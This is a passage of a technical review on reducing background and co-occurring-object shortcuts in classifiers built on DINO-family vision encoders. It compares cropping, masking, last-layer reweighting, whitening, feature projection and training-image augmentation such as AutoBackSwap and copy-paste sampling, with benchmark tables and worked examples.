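| Spawrious many-to-many | 71.4 | 72.4 | 64.6 |
| MetaShift cats and dogs | 72.1 | 73.5 | 76.6 |
| MetaShift Animals | 68.8 | 63.5 | 70.8 |

iFAM's lead on Waterbirds is tiny. Each of the two groups of water birds contains 642 test images, so if one of them is the worst group, 0.8 points amounts to about five birds.

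The MetaShift results support the claim that pretrained attention generalises better, but the results on many-to-many Spawrious contradict it. iFAM led there by almost eight points using ViT-B, which has less than a tenth of ViT-G's parameters, although iFAM could fine-tune its ViT-B. On MetaShift Animals, a linear probe on whole images with ViT-G outperformed both methods.

The other argument against iFAM is that it relies more than attention crops do on the bird being near the centre of the image. Rammohan and colleagues drew this conclusion after sorting the 5,794 Waterbirds test images by the bird's distance from the centre. Between the 1% of images with the most central birds and the 1% with the least central, worst-group accuracy fell from 100.0% to 81.8% with iFAM and from 83.3% to 72.7% with attention crops.

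Each of these subsets has only 58 images, and some groups within them have fewer than 20. Scores of 81.8% and 72.7% correspond to 9 and 8 correct answers out of 11. If those scores are out of 11, iFAM's 18-point fall amounts to two birds, and the difference between the methods on off-centre birds amounts to one. iFAM's reported overall accuracy on the same 58 images, 98.3%, allows only one mistake, so it may be averaged differently from the group scores.

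The larger subsets are more informative. iFAM's worst-group accuracy was 92.3% on the 580 least central birds and 96.6% on the 580 most central. The attention crops scored 84.6% and 78.0%, respectively. iFAM may be slightly less accurate when birds are off-centre, but it scored higher than the crops in both subsets. This comparison used a weaker version of the cropping method, with ViT-S for both steps and a single crop, not the version that scored 95.3%.

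There is still good reason to expect iFAM to favour the centre somewhat, because one of its training losses assumes that the background is more likely to lie near the edges of the image. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* switches this loss off for chest X-rays, where the assumption may not hold. Training on Waterbirds without the loss and retesting the off-centre birds would show whether the loss causes the drop.

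### When the selection is wrong

Cropping cannot help if the crop contains the shortcut. An attention map highlights whatever is conspicuous, so a tractor beside a distant cow could fill the first crop. The classifier would then have less information about the cow than it would from the whole image. The rule also places the second crop elsewhere even when the first contains the whole animal, as in the example with the man's hand. A square crop or mask also cannot separate things that overlap, such as a cow's neck and the rein across it.

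Using labels to learn which parts of an image to keep does not reliably solve this, because the labels may favour the shortcut too. When set to use two parts on MetaShift, iFAM assigned one to cats and dogs and the other to objects that often accompany them. Rammohan and colleagues also tried GradCAM, which uses a trained classifier's gradients to find the regions behind its prediction. If the classifier is biased, these regions are a poor guide to what it should use. Crops chosen this way scored 62.9% on Waterbirds, 30 points below the whole image.

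Other labels do not concern the main object. In the CelebA task of recognising blond hair, the default crops missed the hair. Accuracy on the worst group, blond men (180 test images), was 31.1% with the whole image and 23.3% with the crops.

To correct the crops, Rammohan and colleagues trained the small adapter network on the task's labels. It adjusts the attention map, which then weights 58 fixed candidate crops. A classifier takes a few training steps on these crops, and the adapter learns to reduce the classifier's error on images held out from the training set. Accuracy on blond men rose to 66.1%, but accuracy on women who are not blond was 87.0%, compared with 95.1% for the whole-image classifier, and overall accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 94.2%. The adapter is a partial remedy, and using it gives up the method's main attraction, which is deciding where to look without training.

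### A segmenter that knows the target's name

A photograph of a cow and a man does not show which of them matters for a task, but the user usually knows that the task is about animals. Segmentation models such as SAM 3 accept a phrase and outline the matching objects, so the user could enter "animal" to keep the cow and mask out the man, however conspicuous he is.

The phrase has to be broader than the classes. A user who wants to know whether an animal is a cow or a horse cannot ask for "cow" without assuming the answer. Asking for "animal" works if the picture contains only one. If a sheepdog stands beside a sheep, "animal" could refer to either, which is the same ambiguity an attention map leaves. For CelebA, "hair" would be a sensible request and would need no adapter.

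Rammohan and colleagues compared their attention crops with TTR, an earlier method that uses the object's name, but did not test SAM 3. TTR groups an image's patches by their CLIP features and keeps the group that best matches a phrase such as "a photo of a bird". Both methods used the same OpenCLIP encoder without training a classifier. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 46.9% for whole images, 64.5% for attention crops and 76.9% for TTR. On the other four tests, attention crops scored 2 to 15 points higher than TTR.

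Knowing the name therefore did not guarantee a better selection. But TTR's groups of patches are much cruder than a good outline, so its results probably understate what a modern segmenter could do. The bird segmentation network in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* is a closer comparison, because it learned to find one kind of object from annotated outlines. Its early masks gave 88.8% on Waterbird200, compared with 86.2% for iFAM. A segmenter is probably the better first choice when the target is easy to name. Attention crops are more useful when the targets are too varied to name or running another large model is impractical.

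### Traces inside the target

Some shortcuts are spread across the whole image. A camera's sharpening and a file's compression alter the pixels of the cow as well as those of the field. If one farm photographed all its cows with the same phone, masking out the background perfectly would still leave traces of that phone in the cow's pixels.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether encoders respond to such traces. They recompressed ImageNet photographs and classified them by their nearest neighbours. In one condition, the test image shared its compression settings with images of the correct class, and in the other with images of the wrong classes. If the encoder ignored compression, accuracy would be the same in both. They measured the effect of cameras similarly, by searching for a matching photograph from a different type of camera.

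DINO and DINOv2 were less sensitive than encoders trained with labels or captions, but they were still affected. Stojnić and colleagues give a similar explanation to the one for backgrounds: two crops of a photograph come from the same camera and the same file, so traces of both help match the crops. DINOv2's random changes to its training crops probably limit the effect. When the team trained a convolutional network with the same kinds of change (colour shifts, blur and conversion to grey), it became much less sensitive to both compression and camera.

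They did not test cropped images. Enlarging a 64-pixel crop to 224 pixels could weaken the traces of compression, but it is uncertain by how much. Neither cropping nor masking is designed to remove these traces, and a heat map would not show whether a classifier relies on them.

An animal's position in the picture is another possible shortcut, for example if a collection shows eagles high in the frame and ducks near the bottom. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict a patch's horizontal and vertical position from its features. They used 100 microscope images of materials, which have no natural top or bottom. The score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average position. The score was 0.66 for the small DINO encoder, 0.86 for the small DINOv2 and 0.97 for a small DINOv3, compared with 0.07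 for a vision transformer trained with ImageNet labels. On everyday textures, the DINO encoders scored between 0.51 and 0.90.

Masking with iFAM leaves the remaining patches in their original positions, so the classifier can still learn that eagles appear near the top of the image. Cropping gives the patches new positions that describe only the crop, so the object's original location is lost unless it can be inferred from another cue, such as an animal cut off at the edge of the photograph.

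Pawlowsky and colleagues reduced the trace in the encoder itself. They removed DINOv2's position vectors and lowered the attention between patches according to their distance, treating opposite edges of the image as neighbours. After they fine-tuned the encoder to reproduce the original features, $R^2$ on the microscope images fell from 0.86 to −0.06, and segmentation of ordinary photographs stayed about as accurate. However, the altered encoder was worse at treating a large object as a whole. In an enlarged photograph of a dog, its features followed local colour and texture more than the original encoder's did. This is a serious drawback for enlarged crops, where the animal often fills the frame.

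## Correcting the classifier on frozen features

Cropping keeps the man beside the cow out of the encoder's input. Changing only the classifier's weights takes less computation and keeps the full photograph. This works if the features describe the cow well but the classifier relies too much on the man.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this premise with ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They trained it on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had its usual background, so the background predicted the label perfectly. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when the birds were shown on plain grey. A network trained with balanced backgrounds reached 94.7% on the grey images. The biased network had therefore learned to recognise the birds almost as well, but its predictions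 often followed the background when the two conflicted.

### Two features and two sets of weights

Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers per image. The bird feature $b$ averages +1 for water birds and −1 for land birds, with a standard deviation of 1. The background feature $s$ is exactly +1 for water and −1 for land. The two kinds of bird are equally common, and 95% of each have their usual background.

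With enough training images, logistic regression (the usual linear probe) learns the score

$$2b+\ln\!\left(\frac{0.95}{0.05}\right)s=2b+2.94\,s$$

and predicts "water bird" when it is positive. A water bird on land has $s=-1$, so its bird feature must exceed 1.47, which happens only 32% of the time. If the training set contains equal numbers of all four groups, the fraction becomes 0.5/0.5, its logarithm is zero, and the background drops out.

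| Training groups | Weight of bird | Weight of background | Accuracy, usual background | Accuracy, unusual background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced (95% usual) | 2 | 2.94 | 99% | 32% |
| Balanced | 2 | 0 | 84% | 84% |

The features and the weight given to the bird are the same in both rows. Balancing lowers average accuracy from 96% to 84% on data with the original proportions, because the background was useful wherever it matched the bird.

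A clearer bird feature reduces both the background bias and the accuracy lost by correcting it. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the unbalanced classifier would be right 90% of the time on unusual backgrounds, and the balanced one would be right 98% of the time on all backgrounds. Better encoders should therefore gain less from new weights.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this idea into a method called *deep feature reweighting* (DFR):

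1. Train a network on the full, unbalanced dataset. With a frozen DINO encoder, this step is unnecessary.
2. Take a smaller set of images and record the group of each one, such as "water bird on land".
3. Keep every image from the smallest group and draw a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
4. Discard the old classifier and fit a new one to the features of this balanced sample.
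5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random samples, and average the resulting weights.

For two classes, with labels $y_i=\pm1$ and features $f_i$, step 4 solves

$$\min_{w,\,c}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot f_i+c)}\right)+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$$

The last term pushes many weights to exactly zero, which limits overfitting when the balanced sample is small compared with the number of features. The user needs group labels to draw the samples and to tune $\lambda$ for worst-group accuracy.

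On Waterbirds, DFR raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected from the two-feature example.

The balance of the retraining set seems to matter more than retraining itself. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority images in both the original training set and the retraining set. Retraining gave significant gains only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original. They used ResNet-50 for images and a language model for text, but the finding should also apply to a probe on DINO features.

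### Results with DINOv2

Rammohan and colleagues applied the second stage of DFR to frozen DINOv2 encoders, averaging the weights from 20 balanced samples. The table shows worst-group accuracy, or worst-class accuracy for MetaShift Animals. The ordinary probes use whole images, and the combined method applies DFR to the features of attention-guided crops.

| Test | ViT-S, ordinary probe | ViT-S, DFR | ViT-S, DFR and crops | ViT-G, ordinary probe | ViT-G, DFR |
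|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.7 | 90.4 | 91.0 | 92.8 | 96.4 |
| Spawrious one-to-one | 71.7 | 74.9 | 88.8 | 77.7 | 89.9 |
| Spawrious many-to-many | 25.0 | 49.9 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 73.9 |
| MetaShift cats and dogs | 56.0 | 54.5 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 74.2 |
| MetaShift Animals | 63.2 | 72.0 | 72.9 | 75.9 | 76.6 |

On Waterbirds, DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 17.7 points with ViT-S and by 3.6 points with ViT-G, which still halved the worst group's error rate. Average test accuracy also rose, from 88.7% to 92.4% with ViT-S. Part of the improvement may come from the data, since DFR retrained on half of the official validation set, which is better balanced than the training set used for the ordinary probe.

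Adding crops to DFR improved results by 13 to 15 points on both versions of Spawrious and on cats and dogs. On Waterbirds and MetaShift Animals, the gain was less than a point, which is within the variation between runs. Crops and balanced weights therefore fix partly different problems. A crop can keep out much of the background information that lies in the same direction as the target, which new weights can't remove.

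However, DFR on whole images with ViT-G beat the combination with ViT-S on all five tests. If group labels are available, a larger encoder is the simpler choice.

### Why DFR can hurt

DFR lowered worst-group accuracy on cats and dogs with every size of DINOv2. The drop was 8.8 points with ViT-L but 2.6 points with ViT-G, which is less than the standard deviation of 3.3 points between runs.

The likely reason is that all cats in the training set are indoors and all dogs outdoors. Rammohan and colleagues had no separate validation set for this test, so they drew the balanced samples from the training images. Those samples contained equal numbers of indoor cats and outdoor dogs but no outdoor cats or indoor dogs. In the two-feature example, the background would then predict the class perfectly, even with the two groups balanced. The images held back for tuning also lacked outdoor cats and indoor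 dogs, so a setting that relied on the background could score very well on them.

DFR also discards images, which makes the new weights less stable. Its preprocessing may also have contributed. Rammohan and colleagues standardised the features, scaling each one to the same variance. In another study, this step lowered the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 probe on Waterbirds.

Missing groups do not fully explain these results, though. DFR gained more than 20 points on the many-to-many version of Spawrious, which also has no mismatched training images. Balancing could not supply the missing combinations, so the gain probably came from another part of the method, such as the penalty on the weights. On MetaShift Animals, balancing may have helped mainly by giving rare classes such as zebras more influence.

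### Inferring the groups from mistakes

When backgrounds aren't labeled, a biased classifier's mistakes can help identify images that contradict the shortcut. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary model, then trains a second one that gives more weight to the images the first misclassified. With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, JTT reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 74.9% for the ordinary network and 92.9% for DFR.

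On frozen features, the second model could be just a new probe. But a probe with enough features may classify all its training images correctly, which leaves no mistakes to learn from. *Automatic feature reweighting* (AFR), which *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) introduced, avoids this by using images the first model has not seen. It retrains only the last layer and gives image $i$ the weight

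$$\omega_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}}{\sum_j\beta_{y_j}e^{-\gamma\hat p_j}}$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability the first model gave the correct class, and $\beta_{y_i}$ is 1 divided by the number of images in that class. With $\gamma=4.4$, an image with $\hat p_i=0.05$ counts about 52 times as much as one from the same class with $\hat p_i=0.95$. At this setting, each of the four groups received between 15% and 31% of the total weight, close to the 25% of perfect balance. With $\gamma=0$, AFR balances only the classes.

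These methods need fewer group labels than DFR, but Kirichenko and colleagues point out that almost all of them still use group-labelled validation images to choose their settings. An image may also get a large weight because the cow is blurred or mislabelled, not because the image contradicts a shortcut. Extra weight on a wrong label makes the classifier worse.

### Rescaling the features

A linear probe may favour the background simply because it causes the largest variation in the features. Probes usually include a penalty on large weights, and a feature with large values needs only a small weight to influence the score. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, wrote the loss so that this preference is visible:

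$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\ln\!\left(1+e^{-y_i\,v\cdot z_i}\right)+\tau\sum_j\frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

The vector $z_i$ holds the features along uncorrelated directions, each rescaled to a variance of 1. The original variance along direction $j$ is $\lambda_j$, and $v_j$ is the influence of that direction on the score. If the background direction has a variance of 25 and the bird direction a variance of 1, the penalty for the same influence is 25 times smaller for the background.

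*Whitening* trains the probe on $z_i$ with an ordinary penalty, $\tau\sum_j v_j^2$, which penalises all directions equally. It requires no group labels. On Waterbirds with a fine-tuned ResNet-50, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over unprocessed features and by 23.6 points over standardised ones. Standardising does not remove correlations between features, so some directions still vary much more than others. Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds, which suggests that DFR may be able to improve on its DINOv2 results with standardised features.

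The method relies on the strongest variation coming from the shortcut. This is plausible for small birds in front of large scenes, but less so for close-ups, where the strongest variation may come from the animal. On a benchmark of sentence pairs, whitening made no significant difference to the ordinary probe. Whitening can also inflate directions that contain only noise, especially when there are few images relative to the number of features, so Holstege and colleagues adjusted the estimated variances to limit this.

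### Removing a background direction

Another approach deletes the background from the feature vector. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 that points from land backgrounds towards water backgrounds, the projection

$$f'=f-(u\cdot f)\,u$$

removes the part of $f$ that lies along $u$. For several perpendicular directions, collected as the columns of $U$, the formula is $f'=(I-UU^\top)f$. The classifier's score becomes

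$$w\cdot f'=\big(w-(u\cdot w)\,u\big)\cdot f$$

This is the score of another linear classifier on the original features, with weights perpendicular to $u$. Reweighting could therefore produce any classifier that projection can, but projection rules out classifiers that use the direction $u$.

An obvious estimate of the background direction is the average feature vector of images with water minus the average for images with land, but removing this direction can seriously damage the classifier. In the unbalanced two-feature example, most birds in the water images are water birds, so the difference is 1.8 along the bird feature and 2 along the background feature. Removing it leaves only $0.74b-0.67s$. For a water bird on water, the two terms nearly cancel, and a classifier based on the sign of this number is right only 54% of the time on usual backgrounds. With balanced groups, the estimated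 direction contains only the background, so projection leaves the bird feature unchanged.

Balanced groups do not guarantee that a real encoder represents birds and backgrounds along perpendicular directions. The direction that distinguishes ducks from sparrows may partly overlap with the one that distinguishes ponds from forests. If the two are 30 degrees apart, removing the background direction halves the difference between the birds' features.

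Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, studied three frozen encoders on Waterbirds: ResNet-50, RegNetY (another convolutional network) and DINOv2 ViT-B. They first looked for individual numbers in the feature vector that responded mainly to the background. To find them, they traced each number's value back to the pixels and compared the average influence of the bird pixels with that of the background pixels.

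With ResNet-50, keeping only the 100 features most tied to the bird, out of 2,048, raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%, but the same selection made the DINOv2 classifier worse. DINOv2's features differed less in how strongly they responded to the background, so most of them probably mix bird and scene.

Darbinyan and colleagues then trained a linear autoencoder, which transforms the features and learns to reconstruct them from the result. It divides the transformed features into $z_y$ for the bird, $z_c$ for the background and $z_n$ for everything else:

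$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{CE}(\hat y,y)+\mathrm{CE}(\hat c,c)+10\,\lVert\hat z-z\rVert+50\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z_y,z_c)$$

The two cross-entropy terms train $z_y$ to predict the bird and $z_c$ to predict the background. The third term penalises errors in reconstructing the original features $z$. The last term uses HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, to discourage $z_y$ and $z_c$ from carrying the same information. Training represents all groups equally, so it needs group labels.

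For all three encoders, a classifier on $z_y$ alone had significantly better worst-group accuracy than one on the original features. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 78.7%, and it rose to 81.7% after $z_y$ was reduced to 20 dimensions, close to the 82.9% of classifiers trained on balanced data. The DINOv2 result is good evidence that a linear transformation can at least partly separate bird from background, even though deleting individual numbers from the features fails.

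A recent method that makes features insensitive to the background works differently, and its published results are for CLIP and a similar encoder, SigLIP 2. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, average the features of one object pasted onto many backgrounds, then retrain the encoder to produce this average whatever the background. This changes the encoder itself, so it is not a projection of frozen features. They did not apply the method to DINOv2, but they did measure how closely its features for a composite image match the sum of its features for the object and the background:

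$$S=\frac{v_{ab}\cdot(v_a+v_b)}{\lVert v_{ab}\rVert\,\lVert v_a+v_b\rVert}$$

The unit vectors $v_a$, $v_b$ and $v_{ab}$ describe the object, the background and the composite. DINOv2 ViT-B scored 0.66, compared with 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2. The low score suggests that subtracting a fixed background vector may work less well for DINOv2. It does not show that DINOv2's features are more biased, because even an encoder that ignored the background completely would score only 0.71 if its object and background vectors were perpendicular.

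### What new weights cannot repair

Both DFR and projection require someone to know the shortcut. Recording whether a cow stands on grass does not balance the photographs for people, fences or camera type. Ten yes-or-no cues would give 1,024 combinations per class, and most would have no photographs. MetaShift Animals already has 73 combinations of class and context among 3,690 training images, an average of about 50 images each. Methods based on the classifier's mistakes don't need a list of cues, but they still need some training images in which the shortcut fails. For this reason, Zaazou and Thomas left DFR and AFR out of their tests with perfectly correlated backgrounds.

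Retraining the classifier cannot recover a target that the features do not encode. Kirichenko and colleagues found that features usually still encoded the target, even in networks trained on strongly biased labels. In the difficult case, each image paired a simple handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit predicted the label perfectly. A frozen DINO encoder has not been trained on the biased labels, so they cannot have removed information about a target such as a cow, but the encoder's original training could still have suppressed it.

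If a probe trained on balanced images reliably recognises the cow in a separate balanced test set, better weights exist. If it fails despite having enough examples, the information may still be present in a form that a linear classifier can't use, or in another part of the network. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer. They retrained the classifier on selected features from all layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks, so it is worth trying a DINO encoder's earlier layers and patch tokens before retraining the encoder.

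## Changing the training images

If no classifier on an encoder's features can tell the cow from the man beside it, the remaining option is to train on different images. Changing the pretraining images alters the features for everyone who downloads the encoder, while changing the labelled images a user collects for one task affects only that user's probe or fine-tuned encoder.

### New backgrounds during pretraining

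DINO's loss rewards features of the meadow because both crops of a photograph show the same meadow. Giving the crops different backgrounds removes much of that reward. Take the earlier example of $K$ scenes and $K$ animals in every combination, where an encoder that sorted images by scene had a loss as close to zero as one that sorted them by animal. Suppose $K=10$, and training replaces the background of the student's crop with a random one in a fifth of cases. The student's crop then shows the teacher's scene 82% of the time, and each of the other nine scenes has a 2% chance of being the teacher's. The lowest loss a scene encoder can reach is

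$$-0.82\ln 0.82-9\times 0.02\ln 0.02=0.87$$

The animal encoder's loss stays near zero. The scene encoder's loss would still be $0.2\ln 10=0.46$ even if the student could recognise the altered crops by their cut edges, because it could not infer the original scene.

*Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) tested this idea on three self-supervised methods (MoCo v2, BYOL and SwAV). It reports substantial improvements on a variety of tasks. It also reports greater robustness to deliberate attacks and on ImageNet-9, natural adversarial examples and ImageNet-Renditions, which contains artworks and other depictions. The ImageNet-9 result is the most relevant here because ImageNet-9 changes the background and keeps the object. BYOL's training closely resembles DINO's, so DINO would likely show a similar effect, though its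 size could differ.

The masks for these augmentations came from a saliency detector that needed no labels. Such a detector marks whatever stands out, so in a photograph of a cow and a man it may keep both. Replacing the background would then not separate the cow from the man.

*Object-Aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) instead replaces random crops of the scene with crops that take account of where the objects are. It reports significant gains in classification, object detection and segmentation on several datasets. With these crops, the student less often has to match a cow to a patch of bare grass. But two crops around the same cow still share the grass at its feet, so training still gives some reward for encoding the background.

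### Matching objects instead of scenes

In the photograph of an ox and a barn, ordinary self-distillation may show the ox to the student and the barn to the teacher. Hızlı and colleagues designed Object-level Self-Distillation (ODIS) to prevent this. ODIS uses a mask of one object to choose crops, so that the student and the teacher both see that object. It also replaces the CLS token with an object token that can draw only on the object's patches. If $m_i$ is 1 for those patches and 0 for all others, the attention weights become

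$$a_i=\frac{m_i\exp(q_{\text{OBJ}}\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j m_j\exp(q_{\text{OBJ}}\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}$$

ODIS applies the restriction in every layer, whereas an earlier object-level method (Hénaff et al., 2021) only averaged the final features inside each mask. ODIS may still let in some background. If the patch tokens attend to one another freely, a token on the ox's flank can absorb information about the barn and pass it to the object token.

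ODIS, which builds on iBOT, reached 82.6% nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet with a ViT-L encoder and a mask for each test image. This was 4.6 points higher than iBOT and 0.6 points higher than the DINOv2 model it was compared with. ODIS does not clearly beat the best DINOv2 model, however, because Oquab and colleagues reported 83.5% for their largest encoder. ODIS still outperformed iBOT by a large margin without masks at test time, which suggests that the training itself improved the features.

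These accuracy gains are weak evidence about background bias. Backgrounds in ImageNet photographs usually match the label, so an encoder can score well whether or not it relies on them. A test such as ImageNet-9, run without masks, would be more informative.

ODIS also needs object masks for its pretraining images. A segmentation program can supply them, but running one on the 1.7 billion images used to train DINOv3 would take a lot of computation, and any object the program missed would get no training target of its own.

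### Composites from 287 labelled images

Changing the images for a single task takes far less work. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) introduced AutoBackSwap, a method that gives each labelled object new backgrounds and needs hand-made masks for only a few hundred images.

For Waterbirds, one person labelled 287 of the 4,795 training images in a little over four hours. A grid divided each image into 16 × 16 squares, and the annotator marked every square that contained part of the bird. A small convolutional network, the *detector*, learned to predict these marks and then processed the whole training set.

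The detector gives each square a probability of containing the bird, and AutoBackSwap applies two thresholds to it. A strict threshold selects the squares for the cut-out bird, so that little of the old background comes with it. A lenient one removes every square that might show the bird from the background, and an inpainting network fills the hole. If $m_i$ is the strict mask for image $x_i$, and $b_j$ is the filled background from image $x_j$, the composite is

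$$\tilde x=m_i\odot x_i+(1-m_i)\odot b_j$$

It keeps the label of $x_i$. The method also rotates, resizes and moves the bird before pasting it.

AutoBackSwap needs no labels for which backgrounds contain water. It picks one of the two bird classes at random, then a background from that class. About 95% of the water birds' backgrounds and 5% of the land birds' show water, so about half of the composites show water for either kind of bird. Drawing from all backgrounds at once would put water behind only about a quarter of the birds of either kind. Worst-group accuracy was nearly the same under the two rules (93.0% and 93.1%), so breaking the link between bird and background seems to matter more than having equal numbers of land and water backgrounds.

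The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. In the columns headed "usual only", the training set contained no birds on unusual backgrounds. Chang and colleagues (2021) also edit the training images, but they use accurate outlines of every bird and two additional losses.

| Method | ResNet-50, all groups | ResNet-50, usual only | ViT, all groups | ViT, usual only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 33.4 | 63.1 | 21.4 |
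| Deep feature reweighting | 90.7 | 15.1 | 87.7 | 20.9 |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 45.5 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.8 |

When the unusual combinations were missing from the training images, AutoBackSwap lost only about a point. Reweighting had no such images to give more weight to, and it did worse than ordinary training with both networks. The ViT comparison probably favors AutoBackSwap slightly, because Roder and Schweighofer did not retune any of the methods for that network.

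The AutoBackSwap experiments did not include a DINO encoder. Reweighting a probe on the largest frozen DINOv2 encoder gave 96.4% on the full Waterbirds set, so AutoBackSwap is most attractive when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut or have no group labels.

More varied training images alone are not enough to reduce background bias. When Roder and Schweighofer trained ResNet-50 with colour changes and two standard ways of mixing images, worst-group accuracy on the "usual only" set fell from 33.4% to 15.9%. They suspect that these changes made the model rely more on backgrounds.

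The quality of the masks matters more than the quality of the filled backgrounds. Filling the hole with the image's average colour lowered performance by only about two points. Marking every square that the bird touched also did little harm, but performance dropped sharply when the masks included only squares that the bird filled completely. Such a mask can cut a wing tip off the bird and leave it in the background, where it can end up behind a bird of the other class.

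### Pasting in unlikely companions

If a detector marks only animals, a man holding a horse's rein counts as background. Swapping backgrounds could therefore also separate horses from the people who appear with them, although Roder and Schweighofer tested only scenes. Gairola and colleagues address co-occurring objects directly by pasting extra objects into training photographs and adding them to the labels.

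Two existing methods already did this. Simple Copy-Paste takes outlined objects from other training photographs, and X-Paste adds objects made by an image generator. Neither considers which objects usually appear together. *Anchor-Atypicality Sampling* (AAS) takes the largest object in the photograph as the anchor $a$ and chooses a class $j$ to paste with probability

$$P(j\mid a)\propto \pi(j)\,e^{\beta A(a,j)},\qquad A(a,j)=\frac{1-\mathrm{NPMI}(a,j)}{2}$$

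Here $\pi(j)$ is the same for every class, and $\beta$, set to 3.5, controls how strongly the rule favours unusual pairs. $A$ is 1 for pairs that never occur in COCO's training photographs.

Suppose the anchor is a cow and the only classes to choose from are horse, laptop and toilet. With the NPMI values from the earlier example, $A$ is 0.385 for the horse and 0.62 for the laptop. If cows and toilets never appear together, $A$ is 1 for the toilet. The exponentials are 3.8, 8.8 and 33.1, so the toilet has a probability of 33.1/45.7, or 72%, compared with 19% for the laptop and 8% for the horse. With $\beta=0$, each would have a probability of one third.

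Setting $\beta$ too high uses too many of the pasted objects on a few extreme pairs. On COCO, raising $\beta$ from 3.5 to 5 for a fine-tuned DINOv3 lowered overall accuracy and widened the accuracy gap between objects with usual companions and objects with unusual ones.

The table shows F1 scores for DINOv3 ViT-B after fine-tuning on COCO. "Typical" and "atypical" describe the companions, and the synthetic scenes come from STRANGE-Bench.

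| Training images | COCO, all | COCO, typical | COCO, atypical | COCO gap | Synthetic, typical | Synthetic, atypical | Synthetic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.9 | 79.8 | 74.3 | 5.5 | 89.7 | 67.5 | 22.2 |
| Simple Copy-Paste | 81.6 | 78.8 | 75.1 | 3.7 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 4.3 |
| X-Paste | 82.1 | 80.2 | 76.1 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 94.4 | −0.7 |
| X-Paste with AAS | 82.5 | 80.6 | 76.8 | 3.9 | 94.6 | 95.5 | −0.8 |

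A smaller gap is useful only if the score with atypical companions rises. Mosaic, which combines four photographs into one, reduced the COCO gap to 4.0 but also lowered the overall score to 69.6.

Ordinary pasting accounts for almost all of the improvement. X-Paste alone closed 22.9 of the 23.0 points on the synthetic scenes and 1.4 of the 1.6 on COCO. Over four training runs each, the COCO gap averaged 4.2 points with X-Paste and 4.1 with AAS added, a difference within the variation between runs.

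Even the small remaining difference may not come from the sampling rule, because the row with AAS includes two other changes that could have helped. The second half of training also used 7,805 generated scenes of unusual combinations, and the final weights were an average of this network's and the X-Paste network's.

### What the fall to −0.8 shows

The larger figure reflects a real change in what the classifier recognises. In the comparison with people, the standard classifier found 67% of targets among objects they never appear with in COCO. X-Paste raised this to 96% and AAS to 97%, about the same as the human result.

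However, the training images resemble the test images. The 7,805 added scenes came from the same pipeline and image generator as STRANGE-Bench, though none of them is in the benchmark. X-Paste's pool of objects also includes some generated by a smaller model in the same Stable Diffusion family. A classifier could therefore do better partly because it has learned how objects look in these generators' images.

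Gairola and colleagues tested several versions of this concern. The added scenes used only 40 of COCO's 80 categories. On benchmark scenes containing only the other 40, the classifier with AAS still scored 95.5 with atypical companions, so it had not just learned particular categories from the added scenes. Replacing COCO's co-occurrence statistics with those of Objects365 throughout training changed no result by more than 0.3 points. They also rendered some scenes again with the smaller Stable Diffusion model, and AAS kept its advantage. That test covered two object detectors but not DINOv3, and the change was mild because the two generators are related.

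The gain almost disappears on Objects365, a harder test that uses real photographs from another collection. The gap between typical and atypical pairs, as defined by that collection's own statistics, was 7.9 points with standard training, 7.8 with X-Paste and 7.7 with AAS. The score with atypical companions rose only from 32.2 to 32.3. Simple Copy-Paste, which uses only objects cut from photographs, did slightly better, with a gap of 7.5 and a score of 33.7.

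A gap of −0.8 therefore shows that fine-tuning can remove the bias in clean synthetic scenes with a few fully visible objects. It is a poor estimate of how much fine-tuning would help with a user's own photographs. The fall from 5.5 to 3.9 on COCO may also overstate the benefit, because the classifier was trained on COCO.

### Training only the probe

When the encoder is frozen, training on edited images can change only how the probe weights the features. Gairola and colleagues tested this setup with DINOv3 ViT-B, using AAS without its generated scenes or weight averaging. Omitting these better isolates the effect of the sampling rule, although each result comes from a single run.

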